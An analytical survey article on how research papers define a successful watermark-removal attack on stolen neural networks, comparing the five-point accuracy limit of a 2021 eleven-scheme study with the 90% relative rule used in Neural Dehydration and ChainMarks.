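# How useful a stolen model must remain for watermark removal to count as a success

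## Why a removal attack must leave the model useful

A model watermark is a hidden signal that the owner of a neural network puts into its weights or behaviour to prove ownership later. Training a large network takes a great deal of data and computing time, while copying the finished weights takes almost none. A watermark doesn't prevent copying, but it lets the owner check a suspicious model for the signal. The owner's marked model is the source model, and the thief's resulting model is the surrogate model. A removal attack is any process that turns a source model into a surrogate meant to fail the ownership check.

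Fingerprints and text watermarks are closely related to model watermarks. A fingerprint is a secret query and response, or some other trait, that identifies a model. Owners insert some fingerprints, and others occur naturally. A text watermark marks a language model's output, which helps a reader tell whether a model produced a given passage. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) points out that this is a separate problem from telling whether a service runs on a copy of a protected model.

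### How an owner checks for the mark

Boenisch, in *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (2021), sorts watermarks by where they are embedded, such as in the model's weights. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues used the weights in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (2017). They averaged the filters in one layer of an image classifier into a single list of numbers and multiplied that list by a secret matrix. Each row of the matrix gives one bit, which is 1 if the product is zero or more and 0 if it is negative. An extra term in the training objective adjusts the weights until the bits match the owner's message, which was 256 bits long in most of their experiments. The owner needs the suspect model's weights to read the message back.

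Other watermarks are embedded in the model's answers. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, collected 100 abstract images, gave each a random label such as "automobile", and trained a classifier to answer with those labels. An unrelated classifier would match them only by chance, so the owner can send this trigger set to a suspect service and count the matches without seeing the weights. For language models, *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (2026) assumes an owner who can only query the suspect model, which the thief may already have compressed or trained further. The signal appears only in one secret domain, such as French text.

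An unmarked model can match part of a watermark by luck, though. The unmarked classifier that Adi and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, gave 7% of the trigger images the label the owner had assigned. When the watermark is a string of message bits, guessing gets about half of them right. The owner therefore needs a decision threshold, a watermark score below which the test no longer recognises the model. Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, a survey and test of eleven watermarks for image classifiers, found no method for setting this threshold in the papers they surveyed, so they estimated the threshold themselves. They generated 100 random keys, scored 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 classifiers against every key, and put the threshold where an unmarked model would pass about one time in twenty. The threshold was 15% of the trigger images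 for the scheme of Adi and colleagues, and 58% of the bits for the scheme of Uchida and colleagues.

A thief can attack the watermark in three ways, which Lukas and colleagues call model modification, input preprocessing and model extraction. Modification changes the weights, for instance by further training or by pruning, which deletes weights that seem to matter little. Preprocessing leaves the weights unchanged and alters each query before it reaches the model, so that a trigger image no longer works as a trigger. Boenisch describes a counterpart on the output side, where the thief looks for likely trigger queries and changes the answers to them. Extraction trains a new model on the source model's answers, in the hope that the copy learns the task but not the watermark. All of these can reduce ordinary performance. Pruning may delete useful weights, a blurred photograph is harder to classify,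 and a copy can reproduce the source model's mistakes and add its own.

### The removal that always works

A thief could remove any kind of watermark by replacing the stolen weights with those of an untrained network of the same shape. An untrained network with ten classes labels about one picture in ten correctly, and it does no better on the trigger set. Adi and colleagues give the example of setting all the weights to zero, which would "completely remove the watermark but also destroy the model".

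This example limits how robustness can be defined. If a watermark had to survive every process to count as robust, none would, because anyone can use this process for free. A definition has to exclude it, and the natural reason is that the thief gains nothing from it. *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (2023) describes an attack scenario in which the thief needs the pirated model to work in order to make money from it. The definition of removal therefore has to include utility, meaning how well the model does its intended work.

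A utility condition does not dispose of every trivial case. Adi and colleagues name another: a thief with unlimited computing power and data can train a new model from scratch, and this model will be accurate and carry no mark. Excluding that case takes a limit on the thief's resources. Adi and colleagues restrict running time. Lukas and colleagues let the thief have labels for at most a third of the data, since a thief with more could do without the theft. *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (2022) allows one hour, roughly the time needed to train the model in question from nothing. (What the thief could get without stealing, the next-best alternative, also bears on how much loss a thief would put up with.)

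The owner also has a trivial strategy, which is to use a checking procedure that always reports a match. This procedure is robust because no attack can make it fail, but it is worthless because it also flags models that were not stolen. Lukas and colleagues therefore require integrity as well as robustness, meaning that the procedure must not report a match for models trained without access to the source model. They estimated their decision thresholds on unmarked models for this reason.

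### Two thresholds

The usual test of a removal attack has two parts, and the attack must meet both:

- the surrogate's watermark score is below the decision threshold;
- the surrogate's loss of utility is no greater than the utility limit.

For classifiers, the standard measure of lost utility is the stealing loss, which is the source model's test accuracy minus the surrogate's, in percentage points. Lukas and colleagues set the limit on this loss at five points.

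The decision threshold and the utility limit are easy to confuse because both are often given as accuracy percentages, but they are unrelated. The decision threshold depends on how often innocent models match the key by chance, which an evaluator can estimate by testing unmarked models. Those tests can't determine the utility limit, which depends on how accurate a stolen model must be to remain useful. *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* counts a watermark as removed if the surrogate has more than 82% test accuracy and less than 30% watermark accuracy. Under this rule, removal fails for a surrogate with 83% test accuracy and 35% watermark accuracy because the watermark is still detectable. It also fails for one with 80% and 5% because the model is not accurate enough, even though the watermark is almost gone. A table that reports only "removed" or "not removed"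 records both results as the same success for the watermark.

Whether a removal attack succeeds can depend on how much accuracy loss is allowed, as *HDMark* (2026) shows for watermarks in hyperdimensional classifiers, which represent each class by one long vector. Pruning pushed the watermark score below the threshold in two of the three models tested. AdaptHD had by then lost 90% of its values and 8.2 points of accuracy, and OnlineHD had lost 98% of its values and 16.4 points. Both watermarks therefore withstand pruning if the limit is a five-point loss, but AdaptHD's does not if the limit is ten. In the third model, the watermark was still fully readable at 50% pruning, although accuracy had already collapsed.

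A thief often has to give up some of the model's usefulness to suppress its watermark. *SAME* (2026) tested a removal method called MEraser on its own watermark for openly released pretrained models, and stronger suppression went with greater loss of utility. The thief can stop at any point in this trade-off, and the utility limit determines whether any of those points counts as success.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) sets both thresholds at their extremes. It defines removal as a mathematical problem in which the surrogate must give exactly the source model's output on every input in its normal operating region, and must answer at least one secret key wrongly. This amounts to a utility limit of zero and a decision threshold of 100%. The definition is clean, but few thieves would insist on identical outputs, and few owners could rely on a test that fails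 after one wrong answer.

### Points and percentages

An absolute limit caps the stealing loss at a fixed number of points, while a relative limit sets a minimum for relative utility, the surrogate's score divided by the score of the model it is compared with. *Neural Dehydration* (2023), which presents a removal attack, uses a relative limit that requires the surrogate to keep at least 90% of the original utility. The paper calls this criterion "slightly different" from the earlier five-point limit.

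The absolute and relative limits differ only slightly for the source models from which Lukas and colleagues trained their extracted copies. One source model had a test accuracy of 94.20% on CIFAR-10, and the other reached 75.48% on ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand classes. For the CIFAR-10 model, a surrogate must score at least 94.20 − 5 = 89.20% under the absolute limit and 0.9 × 94.20 = 84.78% under the relative limit.

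| Source model's accuracy | Lowest surrogate, five-point limit | Lowest surrogate, 90% relative limit | Loss the relative limit allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94.20% | 89.20% | 84.78% | 9.42 points |
| 75.48% | 70.48% | 67.93% | 7.55 points |

So on CIFAR-10 the relative limit lets the thief lose nearly twice as much accuracy as the absolute limit does. A surrogate with 87% accuracy and no readable watermark counts as a success under the relative limit but a failure under the absolute one. The gap narrows as the source model gets weaker, because the relative limit allows a loss of a tenth of the source model's accuracy. The two limits coincide at a source accuracy of 50%. Below that, as can happen on a hard benchmark, the relative limit is stricter.

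What either form means in practice depends on the model's original accuracy. A five-point loss in accuracy raises the CIFAR-10 model's error rate from 5.8% to 10.8%, nearly doubling the number of mistakes. The same loss raises the ImageNet model's error rate from 24.5% to 29.5%, an increase of about a fifth.

### What the first papers reported

The founding papers set no numerical threshold for how useful a stolen model must remain after watermark removal. Uchida and colleagues' fidelity requirement constrains the owner, whose embedding of the watermark should not degrade the network. Their robustness requirement is that the mark should withstand modifications such as fine-tuning and compression, but it doesn't specify how well the modified network must work.

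This hardly matters in their fine-tuning experiments, where they report test error beside the state of the watermark. After further training without the watermark term, all 256 bits were intact and the test error was 7.69%, slightly down from 7.97%. For pruning, they report the state of the watermark but not the accuracy of the pruned networks. No bit was wrong after they removed 65% of the marked layer's weights, and two of 256 were wrong after 80%. They argue that the mark is robust enough because published compression work had pruned the convolutional layers of two well-known networks by 16% to 65% and by 42% to 78%. Using ordinary engineering practice in place of a utility limit is sensible, but these figures come from other networks and don't establish whether this one still worked at 80% pruning.

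Adi and colleagues came closer to the modern test by defining unremovability as a game. The attacker wins by producing a model that fails the ownership check and is approximately as accurate as the original. The definition uses the symbol ≈ without specifying how close the two accuracies must be. Elsewhere they ask, "when is it still my model?", and answer that the owner can claim a model that remains accurate on both the test set and the trigger set, with the same error tolerance for both. They leave a theoretical boundary to future work.

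Their tables list accuracy on the task and on the trigger images side by side, but some rows are hard to judge without thresholds. After they retrained a watermarked ImageNet classifier to recognise the CIFAR-10 classes, it scored 90.53% on the new task and still gave the secret label for 24% of the trigger images. They call the 24% significant because there are a thousand possible labels. Lukas and colleagues later estimated a threshold of about 0.7% for this scheme on ImageNet, which supports that judgement.

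Recent work is still vague about how useful the model must remain. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (2025) defines a successful fine-tuning or pruning attack as one that removes the watermark "while maintaining model performance". MPAI's *Neural Network Traceability* (2025), a specification from an international standards organisation, omits the condition from its robustness test. The tester applies a fixed list of modifications up to a stated intensity, such as pruning up to 90% of the smallest weights in every layer, and counts the detector's errors. The test doesn't measure whether the modified network still works, so losing the watermark counts against it even if the modifications also ruin the model. The IEEE, the engineering association, has adopted MPAI's earlier watermarking specification as a standard.

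### What each study has to choose

Putting a number on "approximately" takes three decisions. The most visible is the size of the limit, and another is the measure of utility. Test accuracy works for a classifier that keeps its original task, but the retrained ImageNet model has no meaningful stealing loss, because its 90.53% and the source model's 66.51% come from different tests. For language models, which do many tasks, *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) averages accuracy over four benchmarks.

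The measured loss in accuracy also depends on which model the attacked one is compared with. The game defined by Adi and colleagues uses the model before watermarking, while Lukas and colleagues use the watermarked source model. These baselines differ by the accuracy lost to watermarking, which was about one point for most of the schemes in *SoK* but more than three for DeepSigns on ImageNet. In that case, a thief allowed to lose five points relative to the watermarked model could end up more than eight points below the unmarked one and still succeed.

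## The five-point limit in a 2021 test of eleven watermarks

Lukas and colleagues replaced "approximately as accurate" with a stealing loss of at most five points. They needed a common rule because they were comparing watermarks that had never faced the same attacks. The inventors of each scheme had claimed it was robust after testing it on its own against a fairly small set of attacks, and they didn't all mean the same thing by "robust". Most didn't say whether robustness covered model extraction, one paper limited the attacker's running time, and the rest claimed their schemes could resist any removal attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) similarly argued that watermarks relying on trigger images failed to prove ownership and that incomplete testing against attackers had hidden the failure.

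The comparison by Lukas and colleagues drew on a survey of 29 ways to derive one model from another. Some were known removal attacks, some were compression or training methods that nobody had yet tried against watermarks, and a few were new. Attacks have improved since then, so the results show only what worked in 2021.

### Eleven schemes and twenty-two thresholds

The eleven schemes put the mark in different places. Several use adversarial examples, which are pictures altered, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier gets them wrong. The last two columns give Lukas and colleagues' estimates of the decision threshold, which is the percentage of the watermark that an examiner must recover.

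| Scheme | What carries the mark | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adi | Abstract images with random labels | 15.0% | 0.7% |
| Content | Pictures of one class with a white square added | 7.2% | 0.2% |
| Noise | Pictures of one class with random noise added | 48.7% | 2.3% |
| Unrelated | Pictures from an unrelated collection | 14.9% | 0.7% |
| Jia (entangled) | Pictures with a small trigger, tied in training to ordinary features | 5.2% | 16.4% |
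| Frontier Stitching | Adversarial examples with their correct labels | 53.3% | 71.6% |
| Blackmarks | Adversarial examples that encode bits | 62.3% | 80.7% |
| Uchida | Weights of one layer | 58.0% | 58.2% |
| DeepMarks | Weights of one layer | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| DeepSigns | Activity inside a hidden layer | 52.5% | 58.5% |
| DAWN | Wrong answers to 1% or 2% of a service's queries | 16.4% | 0.6% |

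The estimates are based on 30 unmarked classifiers for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet. The ImageNet classifiers were public pretrained models, and many had a different architecture from the source model.

Some thresholds differ widely between the datasets. The one for Noise is 48.7% on CIFAR-10 and 2.3% on ImageNet, so an owner can't reuse one model's threshold for another. Thresholds also differ between schemes, which makes raw scores hard to compare. A score of 60% is just above the threshold for Uchida's scheme but far above the one for Adi's. To plot all the schemes on one chart, Lukas and colleagues rescaled each scheme's scores so that the threshold is 0.5 and a perfect match is 1. On that scale, 79% for Uchida's scheme and 57.5% for Adi's both become 0.75.

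The researchers carefully estimated 22 decision thresholds, one for each scheme on each dataset, using many unmarked models. They did no similar work for the utility limit, which they set at five points for every scheme and dataset.

### What the thief has to work with

How much accuracy a stolen model loses in an attack depends partly on what the thief has to repair the damage, and the most important resource in this test is data. For attacks that modify the stolen weights, Lukas and colleagues gave the owner two thirds of the training pictures and the thief the remaining third. A few of these attacks use the true labels, but in the rest the thief uses the source model's predictions as labels.

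Extraction needs more data, so the thief in this test had the whole training set without its labels. On CIFAR-10, a thief needs at least about 20,000 pictures to train a copy from scratch, or about 5,000 when starting from a network already trained on other pictures. On ImageNet, either route takes at least 500,000 of the 1.28 million training pictures. These minimums depend on the utility limit as well as on the watermark, because the attack counts only if the copy comes within five points of the source model. With a looser limit, a thief would need fewer pictures.

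The attacker needs the right kind of pictures as well as enough of them. The test also included an extraction attack that uses labelled pictures from a different collection. On CIFAR-10 almost all the watermarks survived it, and on ImageNet the surrogate never became accurate enough. The small losses in the main results therefore apply to a thief who has plenty of pictures of the right kind and lacks only the labels. The thief also knows the source model's architecture and which watermarking scheme the owner used, though not the secret key.

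The test sets no limit on the thief's computing power. Several earlier papers, including those of Uchida and Adi and their colleagues, had claimed robustness only against a thief with limited computing resources. Lukas and colleagues reject that restriction because nobody has shown that removing a watermark must be computationally hard, in the way that breaking a cipher is meant to be, and because the computing is cheap. Training ResNet-50, the architecture they used for ImageNet, takes about 100 hours on a single Tesla P100 graphics processor, which rented for 43 cents an hour, for a total of about $43. Transfer learning, the extraction attack that starts from an already trained network, takes 23 hours and costs about $10. They conclude that the price is "almost insignificant" and unlikely to deter a thief.

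The argument holds for these classifiers. It also means that the thief could train a model honestly for 43 dollars if labels were available. The thief's reason to steal in this test is therefore a lack of labels, which is why the researchers limit how many the thief has.

### How the limit enters the payoff

Watermarks and attacks both have adjustable settings, such as the size of the white square in the Content scheme or the share of weights that a pruning attack deletes. A badly chosen setting can make a good watermark look weak or a good attack look harmless. Lukas and colleagues therefore treat the choice of settings as a zero-sum game, in which whatever the thief gains the owner loses. It works as follows:

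1. The researchers list several settings for the watermark and several for the attack.
2. They run every attack setting against every watermark setting, and record the surrogate's watermark score and test accuracy each time.
3. They turn each result into a payoff. If the watermark is still readable, or if the surrogate has lost more than five points, the payoff is zero. Otherwise it equals the surrogate's test accuracy.
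4. For each watermark setting, they find the highest payoff the thief can reach. The owner then picks the watermark setting for which that highest payoff is lowest.

If V(a, d) is the payoff of attack setting a against watermark setting d, the owner picks the d that minimises the maximum of V(a, d) over all a. The scheme is robust if this maximum is zero, because no attack in the test can then defeat the chosen setting.

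The utility limit applies at step 3, before either side chooses anything. It determines which results become zeros, so it can change the choices as well as the verdict. In an invented example, watermark setting A leaves the marked model at 94% accuracy and setting B leaves it at 92%.

| Watermark setting | Attack | Surrogate's accuracy | Watermark readable? | Loss in points | Payoff, five-point limit | Payoff, ten-point limit |
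|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 93.0% | yes | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 2 | 88.5% | no | 5.5 | 0 | 88.5 |
| B | 1 | 88.0% | no | 4.0 | 88.0 | 88.0 |
| B | 2 | 90.0% | yes | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |

With a five-point limit, neither attack earns anything against A, so the owner picks A and the scheme counts as robust. With the same attacks and models but a ten-point limit, attack 2 succeeds against A and earns 88.5. The thief can earn at most 88.0 against B, so the owner switches to B, the thief uses attack 1, and the scheme fails.

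The switch to B looks odd from the owner's side because it lowers the accuracy of the owner's model by two points and that of the stolen model by only half a point. The owner can still prefer B because the payoff depends on the stolen model's accuracy and not on the owner's. Embedding reduced accuracy only slightly for most of the schemes in the actual test, so the distortion there was probably small, but an evaluator who reused the game with a more damaging watermark would have to watch for it.

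The procedure finds the best setting for an owner who must commit first, facing a thief who can then respond. Lukas and colleagues call the outcome a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side could gain by changing only its own setting, but the procedure doesn't guarantee one. In the ten-point case above, an owner who knew that the thief would use attack 1 would go back to A. Having the owner commit first is arguably the better model of theft, since the watermark is already in the weights when the thief gets them.

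### A security game with no accuracy term

The paper also gives a more formal definition of success, in the style of cryptography, that omits the utility condition. It describes a game that starts with two well-trained, unmarked models. The owner embeds a watermark in one, and the thief attacks that model to produce a surrogate. A coin toss then decides whether the owner receives the surrogate or the model that was never marked, and the owner runs the ownership check to identify it. The thief wins if the check is right no more than about half the time.

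These steps don't require the surrogate to work. A thief who hands over an untrained network wins, because the check finds no watermark in either that network or the unmarked model and so is right only half the time. Lukas and colleagues clearly don't intend this, since they write just before the game that the surrogate must be about as accurate as the source model, and they apply the five-point limit in every experiment. But the game, which they present as the formal version of their success criterion, leaves out the accuracy requirement and tests only for the watermark.

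*Analyzing Threats of Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (Lukas, 2024), a doctoral thesis that revises the 2021 study, adds an accuracy term to the game. The examiner now scores 1 only if the ownership check is right and the drop in accuracy is below a set bound. Read literally, this still doesn't rule out the untrained network, because too large a drop makes the score zero, and the thesis treats a low expected score as a sign that the watermark lacks robustness or integrity.

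A definition elsewhere in the thesis handles the problem better. Lukas calls a watermark robust if an attack has only a small probability of producing something that both escapes the check and is still high quality. An untrained network escapes the check but fails on quality, so it doesn't count against the watermark. The definition scores quality as 1 if it is high and 0 otherwise, but doesn't set the cutoff. For the classifier experiments, the thesis keeps the cutoff at five points.

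### What the attacks achieved

None of the eleven schemes was robust. On CIFAR-10, Lukas and colleagues found an attack on every scheme that removed the watermark while lowering accuracy by less than one point. Removal was harder on ImageNet, where it lowered accuracy by about three points for the entangled watermark of Jia and colleagues and by at most two for the others. All of these losses are well below the limit, so the finding that no scheme was robust doesn't depend on the limit being as high as five points.

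The limit makes no difference for one scheme, DeepSigns, which stores its message in the activity of a hidden layer. A thief can reorder the neurons in that layer, which destroys the message without changing any of the model's answers. Because the model loses no accuracy, the removal would count as a success even if the limit allowed no loss.

Attacks that only alter the queries often lowered the watermark score but rarely pushed it below the threshold. Attacks that modify the weights removed every watermark except the entangled one on ImageNet. Extraction attacks were the most effective against most of the schemes, but they were also slower. Transfer learning needed only about 40% of the normal training time on CIFAR-10 and about a quarter on ImageNet.

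Lukas and colleagues also looked for a single attack that removes every watermark, so that a thief would not need to know the owner's scheme. They found none for ImageNet, where the Noise and Blackmarks watermarks withstood transfer learning. They name transfer learning as such an attack for CIFAR-10, but their own summary table lists DAWN as surviving it, and they write elsewhere that only an attack designed specifically for DAWN removes it on that dataset. The thesis repeats both statements. Combining transfer learning with label smoothing, a standard training technique that makes a model less certain of its answers, removed all eleven watermarks on both datasets.

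A tick for "robust" in the summary table can also mean that the surrogate was too inaccurate to count. The clearest case is the extraction attack that uses pictures from a different collection. It removed the watermarks of Uchida's scheme, DeepMarks and DeepSigns on CIFAR-10, but the table marks all three as robust against it on ImageNet, where the researchers report that they couldn't train an accurate surrogate this way. Those ticks are evidence that the attack fails to produce a useful model, but they don't show whether the watermark would have survived in a better one.

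The reason watermarks are harder to remove from ImageNet models than from CIFAR-10 models is not entirely settled. Lukas and colleagues believe that the ImageNet task and model are more complex and that attacks reduce accuracy more on ImageNet. A scheme's record on one dataset was a poor guide to its record on the other. Frontier Stitching, for example, survived retraining from scratch on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10, and DAWN survived it only on CIFAR-10.

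Later attacks have made the entangled watermark look weaker than it did in 2021. *Class-feature Watermark* (2025) reports an attack that cut the watermark's success rate by 91.25% on CIFAR-10 while lowering accuracy by only 0.54%. Embedding the watermark had lowered accuracy by 1.5%. *SEW* (2026) tests a newer scheme against six removal attacks and finds that harsher fine-tuning and pruning remove more of the mark but also lower ordinary accuracy.

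### Why five?

Lukas and colleagues do not derive the five-point limit. They introduce it in one sentence as the largest loss at which they consider a surrogate well-trained, and Lukas repeats that sentence in 2024 without further argument.

One reason not to set the limit much lower is that if an owner will accept a loss of about one point to mark a model, a thief who gets the model for nothing will presumably accept the same. Another is measurement error. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test pictures, and for a classifier with 94% accuracy, chance differences in which pictures are included shift the result by roughly a quarter of a point. Whether a model met a half-point limit would therefore depend partly on chance.

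It is harder to say why the limit shouldn't be higher. A classifier that loses six or eight points of accuracy isn't obviously worthless, and whether a thief would still want it depends on what else the thief could get. The experiments measure only how much accuracy each attack removes, which isn't enough to determine how much loss is too much.

Average accuracy can also understate the damage to a model. Lukas and colleagues found that with some schemes, including Content and the entangled watermark, the source model could unlearn an entire class while the owner was embedding the mark. On ImageNet this lowered test accuracy by only about 0.1%, because the class is one of a thousand. They argue that the real impact is greater than the average suggests and recommend that evaluators check the accuracy of individual classes.

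The same arithmetic applies to a stolen model, although the study reports the effect only for embedding. If the test set has equally many pictures of each class, one ImageNet class can contribute at most a tenth of a point to average accuracy. A surrogate could fail on every picture from 50 classes and still be within the five-point limit, provided it did as well as before on the other 950. The limit is much stricter about lost classes on CIFAR-10, where losing one of the ten classes, if it is of average difficulty, lowers average accuracy by more than nine points.

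How much the lost classes matter depends on what the thief plans to do with the model. For the entangled watermark on ImageNet, the researchers added the trigger to pictures of tiger sharks and taught the model to call them hammerheads. A thief who wanted to sort photographs of furniture wouldn't care if the model had become useless on sharks, but one who wanted to sell a service to marine biologists would care a great deal, even though the stealing loss would be nearly the same for both.

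### Guidelines that leave out the limit

Lukas and colleagues end with a checklist, based partly on their results, for anyone who wants to claim that a watermark is robust. Because robustness on one dataset didn't carry over to the other, they recommend testing on a small dataset, one with large pictures and one with many classes. ImageNet can serve as the last two. They also recommend reporting how much data and how many true labels each attack used.

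A paper should also explain how it sets its decision threshold, because without one nobody can disprove its claim of robustness. It should list the settings of both the watermark and the attack, and judge the scheme at the outcome of the game, so that a failure can't be blamed on a careless choice of settings. It should report accuracy for each class and give running times as a share of the time needed to train the model from scratch.

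The checklist requires evaluators to justify the decision threshold but gives no advice about the utility limit, so they could follow it exactly and still choose any limit on accuracy loss without explanation. The argument for explaining the threshold applies equally well to the limit, because a claim that no attack removes a watermark is just as hard to disprove if its author hasn't fixed how accurate the surrogate must be.

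Later studies have kept the 2021 study's approach to setting decision thresholds but changed its utility limit. *ChainMarks* (2025) estimates thresholds in much the same way, from random keys on an unmarked model, but allows a 1% probability of a false alarm instead of 5%. It replaces the five-point limit with a requirement that the surrogate keep at least 90% of the watermarked model's accuracy.

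## The ninety per cent rule, used by an attack and by a defence

*ChainMarks* and *Neural Dehydration* both count a removal as successful only if the surrogate keeps at least 90% of the source model's accuracy. *ChainMarks* uses this limit to argue that the watermark it presents resists removal, while *Neural Dehydration* uses it to argue that ten published watermarks do not resist its removal attack.

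### A thief with a thousand pictures

The attack in *Neural Dehydration* is meant for a thief who has the weights but very little data. All ten watermarks consist of secret trigger pictures with assigned labels. A model that has memorised these pictures holds traces of them in its weights, and the attack uses those traces to make the model forget them. The thief doesn't need to know which watermarking scheme the owner used.

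In the experiments, the thief has either 1,000 labelled pictures of the kind the model was trained on (2% of the CIFAR-10 training set), 2,000 unlabelled pictures from a different collection, or no pictures. The experiments with no pictures cover only the five schemes that give every trigger the same label.

The paper justifies its looser limit by this shortage of data, since the 2021 study with the five-point limit gave the thief about a third of the training set. That explains why the losses are larger, but not why a thief would accept them. The paper's figures suggest that a thief would accept them because the alternative is worse. When a thief with the same 1,000 pictures trained a new model on the source model's answers, it reached only 45% to 49% accuracy, compared with 86% for the stolen model.

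Six of the ten schemes also appeared in the 2021 test. Of the other four, Piracy and Mark alter certain pixels according to the owner's signature, and Blind hides a logo in ordinary pictures. The fourth, exponential weighting, trains the network on ordinary pictures with wrong labels and changes how the network uses its weights during that training. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

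| Scheme | Before the attack | Lowest accuracy allowed | After, 1,000 labelled pictures | After, 2,000 from elsewhere | After, no pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 93.8 | 84.4 | 93.1 | 92.5 | 89.8 |
| Noise | 94.1 | 84.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 | 88.6 |
| Unrelated | 93.7 | 84.3 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 88.8 |
| Piracy | 93.3 | 84.0 | 91.4 | 90.1 | 90.0 |
| Jia (entangled) | 94.0 | 84.6 | 93.3 | 92.6 | 90.7 |
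| Adi | 93.9 | 84.5 | 86.0 | 80.4 | not tested |
| Frontier Stitching | 93.0 | 83.7 | 88.1 | 86.2 | not tested |
| Exponential weighting | 92.9 | 83.6 | 88.2 | 83.5 | not tested |
| Blind | 91.2 | 82.1 | 90.1 | 88.8 | not tested |
| Mark | 94.0 | 84.6 | 88.5 | 87.0 | not tested |

The watermark score fell below the decision threshold in every case except one, Adi's scheme with pictures from elsewhere. With labelled pictures, the attack defeated all ten schemes. For six of them the model lost less than two points of accuracy, so those six removals would count as successes under almost any limit on accuracy loss.

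The results for the other four schemes depend more on the rule. The thief loses 7.9 points removing Adi's scheme and 5.5 removing Mark, so neither would count as removed under the five-point limit. Frontier Stitching and exponential weighting would only just count, at 4.9 and 4.7 points. Adi's scheme is also close to the threshold on the other test. The paper rescales its watermark scores, but if we convert them back, the surrogate still gave the secret label for about 13% of the triggers, against a threshold of 14.25%.

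Exponential weighting is even closer to the limit when the thief has only pictures from elsewhere. The surrogate's accuracy is 83.5%, and 90% of the source model's is 83.6%. The paper counts this scheme among nine that the attack cracks in that setting, but by its own rule the number is eight. The gap of 0.1 percentage points is well within measurement error, so it doesn't show that the scheme resisted the attack, but under a fixed limit the attack still counts as a failure.

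### How the earlier attacks fared

The paper also ran six older attacks on the CIFAR-10 models and judged them by the same two-part test. Five of them used 1,000 labelled pictures. The most successful of these, a form of fine-tuning, defeated two of the ten schemes, three others defeated one each, and one defeated none. The paper also tried two of these five with pictures from elsewhere. With those pictures, Distraction defeated Unrelated and Piracy, which brings its total to three schemes, and the other attack defeated none. The sixth attack, simple pruning, needs no data and defeated one of the five schemes in that setting.

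The results for Piracy depend heavily on the accuracy condition. With labelled pictures, three of the older attacks pushed its watermark score well below the threshold, but their surrogates had only 66% to 71% accuracy, so none of the three counts as a success. With pictures from elsewhere, Distraction succeeded narrowly, with a watermark score just below the threshold and a surrogate accuracy of 84.2%, where the rule requires 84.0%. Accuracy fell by 9.1 points, so the attack would fail under a five-point limit.

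In one case the older attack, pruning, did better. The model lost 3.4 points when pruning removed the Noise watermark and 5.5 points when the new attack did, with neither attack using data. Both count as successes under the 90% rule, but only pruning would under a five-point limit.

### The other two datasets

The paper describes its results on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-100, small pictures in a hundred classes, as similar to those on CIFAR-10. Its appendix gives the figures, and applying the paper's own criterion to them produces these counts of defeated schemes:

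| Dataset | 1,000 labelled pictures | 2,000 from elsewhere | No pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 5 of 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 5 of 5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 5 |

The claim that the attack erases all ten watermarks therefore holds for only one dataset and one level of data. In the other cases, the attack usually weakens the watermark a great deal but does not bring it below the threshold.

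A looser utility limit would not help much with these failures, because most of them happened when the watermark survived. On MNIST with labelled pictures, the four surviving schemes kept between 3 and 8 of their 100 triggers, while the surrogates lost at most about two points of accuracy. The thresholds for those schemes are below 1%, so a single surviving trigger is enough to identify the model. On CIFAR-100, the surrogates also lost too much accuracy against two schemes, 13 points with exponential weighting and 11 with Adi's scheme. Both watermarks were still readable.

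On an easy task, a relative limit can allow a large rise in errors. On MNIST, the attack used no data to remove the Unrelated watermark and lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 89.3%. This counts as a success because the model kept 90.3% of its original accuracy. But its error rate rose from about 1% to nearly 11%, and few thieves would want a model that misreads so many digits.

More data reduces the loss, as the paper shows for Frontier Stitching on CIFAR-10. The thief loses 4.9 points with 2% of the training set, 2.6 points with 5%, and only 0.2 points with a third. With a third, however, the watermark score rises back to just above the threshold.

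An owner can also give up accuracy to resist the attack. One defence in the paper is differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that the network memorises individual pictures less precisely. At the two strongest settings, the attack left the Content watermark intact, but the owner's model was only 57% or 62% accurate. Another defence adds decoy triggers to mislead the attack, and lowers the accuracy of the owner's model by about three points on average. The thief's relative utility does not include either loss, because it is measured against the accuracy of the watermarked model.

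### The same rule in a defence paper

*ChainMarks* makes its trigger pictures by repeatedly applying a one-way function to a secret key. Each picture looks like random noise and is easy to compute from the one before it, but nobody can work backwards along the chain. The labels come from the owner's digital signature. The main purpose is to stop ambiguity attacks, in which a thief invents a second set of triggers and claims to be the owner. This is hard because the invented triggers would have to form a chain as well as produce the right labels.

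The paper compares this scheme with four older ones under one ambiguity attack and 16 removal attacks. The removal attacks range from compressing the query pictures to model extraction, where the thief has the whole training set. They do not include the attack from *Neural Dehydration*.

The next table counts the successful removal attacks and gives the mean test accuracy before and after. The means also include the ambiguity attack.

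| Scheme | Successes of 16, CIFAR-10 | Successes of 16, CIFAR-100 | Mean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Mean accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChainMarks | 1 | 1 | 91.5% to 78% | 68.3% to 68% |
| Adi | 2 | 1 | 91.6% to 77% | 68.5% to 69% |
| Noise | 2 | 1 | 91.1% to 81% | 67.8% to 73% |
| Content | 5 | 3 | 91.0% to 56% | 68.1% to 52% |
| Unrelated | 5 | 3 | 90.9% to 53% | 67.6% to 51% |

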